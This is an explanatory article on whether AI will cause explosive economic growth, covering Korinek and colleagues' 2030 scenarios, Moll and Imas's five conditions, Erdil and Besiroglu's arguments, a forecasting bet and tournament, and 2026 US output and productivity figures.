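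GATE's results therefore depend heavily on how fast automation happens, and the model leaves out several things that could slow it. In the model, automation follows from computing power, so a hospital can automate without waiting for regulatory approval, suitable robot bodies or a new way of organising its wards. The simulation is better at showing the effects of very fast automation than at predicting whether it will happen.

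### Three scenarios for 2030

The most detailed recent simulation is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026. Korinek and colleagues simulate the US economy to 2030 using a task model with σ = 0.5. Their three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 but differ in how fast AI improves and spreads and how many jobs it displaces.

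| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| Growth of output per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
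| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Net return to capital (6.5% without AI) | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all human work by 2030. The model caps this share at 62 percent, the fraction of employment in cognitive occupations. Much of the 15 percent growth comes from AI spreading to new work, so the economy could not keep growing at that rate for long without robots.

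Total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. Cognitive workers as a group lose 31 percent of their pay. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of output, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, would make up for this loss.

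The effect on the average wage depends on how much more capital people supply when returns rise. The model assumes that a 1 percent rise in the gross return, for example from 11.5 to 11.6 percent, increases the capital stock by 3 percent. Under that assumption, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 10 percent higher than without AI. If the capital stock increased by only 1 percent, the average wage would end up 9 percent lower than without AI. If investors supplied any amount of capital at the old return, it would end up 30 percent higher.

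The model may understate the return. Korinek and colleagues leave out the rule that links the return to consumption growth, and they note that including it could raise the return substantially. With impatience (ρ) at 2 percent and η at 1, a household whose consumption grew 15 percent a year would require a return of 17 percent, about twice the 8.3 percent in the table.

AI's effect on research is small in all three scenarios. Research's share of output rises slowly, at the same rate with or without AI, so AI helps research mainly by making the economy bigger. In the extreme scenario, the larger research budget would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but only 0.6 percent of that arrives by 2030. The scenarios fix the pace of AI progress in advance, so new ideas do not improve AI or automate more tasks, and the model cannot produce a growth explosion. The model also leaves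 out progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030.

These omissions do not mean that Korinek and his co-authors reject explosive growth. They regard their estimate of AI's effect on innovation as a likely lower bound, and Korinek also co-wrote Davidson and colleagues' research-feedback model, which allows for explosive growth.

The Anthropic Institute is part of the AI company Anthropic, and Jones, one of the five authors, is a paid Anthropic employee on leave from Stanford. The paper states that the views are the authors' own. Its estimate of how many tasks AI affects comes from data on the use of Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic benefits if people expect AI to be important, but the paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, and readers can change the assumptions in an online version.

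Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults and ran the answers through the model. The median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Respondents disagreed widely about what AI will be able to do. 39 percent expect it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, and 40 percent think it never will.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Many people in the AI industry expect faster growth than this. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written of 30 percent or more. They agree that AI's abilities are exploding, and that a textbook growth model can turn this into explosive growth. But they think that five conditions would all have to hold:

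1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

If fast growth requires all five conditions, it can be unlikely even when each one is plausible. For example, five independent conditions with a 70 percent chance each would all hold only 17 percent of the time. The conditions here are correlated, because AI that could automate the whole economy quickly could probably automate much of research too, so the chance that all five hold is higher than the product of their individual probabilities.

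Some of these conditions may also be unnecessary. In the linear model, growth can reach 19 percent a year without any technical progress. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15.4 percent with almost no help from research and no automation of physical work, although that pace would not last. The first three conditions are more important. If automation is slow, or people spend most of their money on things machines cannot make, growth stays low in most of these models.

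Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and note that even this would be a huge change. Output doubles in 15 years at 4.7 percent growth, while at 16.6 percent it rises tenfold in that time and a hundredfold in 30 years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris making a similar point about the recent world average of 3.5 percent. A century at that rate would make the economy about 30 times as large, and it could not grow that much by using 30 times as much of today's resources.

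Moll has also bet on slow growth. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026), he and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, at any point up to the end of 2033. Using the previous peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

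The bet is about a more extreme outcome than the article. If growth reached 12 percent a year in 2030 and stayed there, Moll would win the bet even though the article was wrong. He would lose in 2030 under the extreme scenario, because its 15.4 percent growth is a continuous rate, equal to 16.6 percent over a full year, or about 16 percent per person.

The odds of 4 to 1 imply a probability of 20 percent, but they don't precisely measure what either side believes. People who expect to be much richer if growth explodes have less use for the winnings, so they may accept these odds only if they think the probability is well above 20 percent. This applies less to MacAskill, whose winnings would go to charity.

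### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu make the most systematic case that AI could cause explosive growth, which they define as world output rising more than 30 percent above its previous peak in a year. They see about even odds of widespread automation followed by such growth by 2100. In their view, most standard growth models predict it once AI can do most or all human work, and many objections are weak because they lack an estimate of how much a bottleneck would slow growth.

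One argument relies on the feedback from research. If machines do all the work and r is 0.32, land and other fixed factors could earn almost a third of income without preventing explosive growth, provided machines can substitute for them as the Cobb-Douglas form assumes.

Another argument needs no technical progress at all. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the computing equipment that replaces one average worker costs less than

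$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, explains the intuition. If AI workers are cheap, people spend much of their extra income on more of them, and the workforce grows by double-digit percentages each year.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain also cost about $15,000 in 2023. They assume that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At 10^16, the lowest figure Restrepo cites, the equipment would have cost $150,000, and people would have had to save everything they produced. If chips have since become cheaper at the rate Epoch AI estimates, that equipment now costs about $45,000 and the required saving rate is 43 percent. The calculation also assumes that software uses computing power as efficiently as a brain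 does, and that computers alone can replace workers, including in physical jobs.

Their third argument is that rapid automation can cause a surge in growth even if it only raises the level of output. This is the strongest reply to Moll and Imas because they make it while accepting that weak links exist. As the GATE example shows, replacing 30 percent of human work within five years could be enough for 20 percent growth. The disagreement is then about whether firms could automate that much work so quickly, and past automation gives little reason to expect that they could.

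Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth but would usually require lasting cooperation between countries, because each would have strong reasons to use the technology. They also name land, energy and the pace of automation as reasons not to be confident in their estimate.

History partly supports both sides. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu argues that growth sped up greatly after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and that poorer countries have often grown at double-digit rates while catching up. His opponent warns that a model becomes less reliable the further it gets from the conditions it was built to explain. Catch-up growth shows that a society can build and reorganise very quickly, but those countries could copy existing technology, whereas the richest countries would have to invent new technology.

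### Why the two sides do not converge

More debate has not brought economists and technologists closer. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 80 AI experts estimated the probability that the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially said 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. The organisers rewarded clear explanations and accurate predictions of what the other group would say. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent, while the experts' was still 25 percent.

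In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

The article, which is sceptical of explosive growth, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people sensibly keep the beliefs they started with. For example, Jones and Tonetti's model produces either explosive or ordinary growth, depending on its assumptions. A reader who doubts the assumptions that lead to explosive growth has no reason to change their mind after seeing the result.

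This explanation fits the models well, since most of them predict similar results for a given pace of automation. But the stalemate may not last. The tournament took place before AI could do most of what it does now, and evidence about how quickly firms automate whole jobs could persuade people in a way that another simulation cannot.

### What the latest figures can distinguish

US output grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But quarterly figures fluctuate a lot. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows annual rates of 0.1 percent at the start of 2025, 4 percent in the next quarter and 0.2 percent at the end of that year.

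AI also explains less of the latest increase than the data-centre boom might suggest. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), written when the estimate was still 3.4 percent, notes that firms imported much of their AI equipment. Imports do not count as US output, so AI investment added much less to growth than firms spent on it. The main change from the previous quarter was that companies added more to their inventories.

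Productivity is a better test, because it measures how much each hour of work produces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these rates for US businesses outside farming:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
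| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Productivity growth over the past year was only 0.2 points above the long-run average. The first estimate, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower, so the revision was larger than that difference. An effect as small as Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year would be undetectable in these data. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points would be visible after several years, but economists would still have to separate it from the effects of other causes.

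The statistics may also miss part of AI's effect or count it at the wrong time. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that they immediately include the large sums firms spend on data centres, which can exaggerate AI's initial contribution. But firms often record the cost of training models as an ordinary expense rather than an investment, and the benefits to other industries may not show up clearly.

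The figures rule out an economy that is already growing explosively. They cannot show which of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios is under way, because all three start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. The difference should be easy to see by 2030. In the substantial scenario, output would then be growing 5.4 percent a year, compared with 4.7 percent in the best year of the dot-com boom, and labour's share of income would be falling by about one percentage point a year. That share was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.
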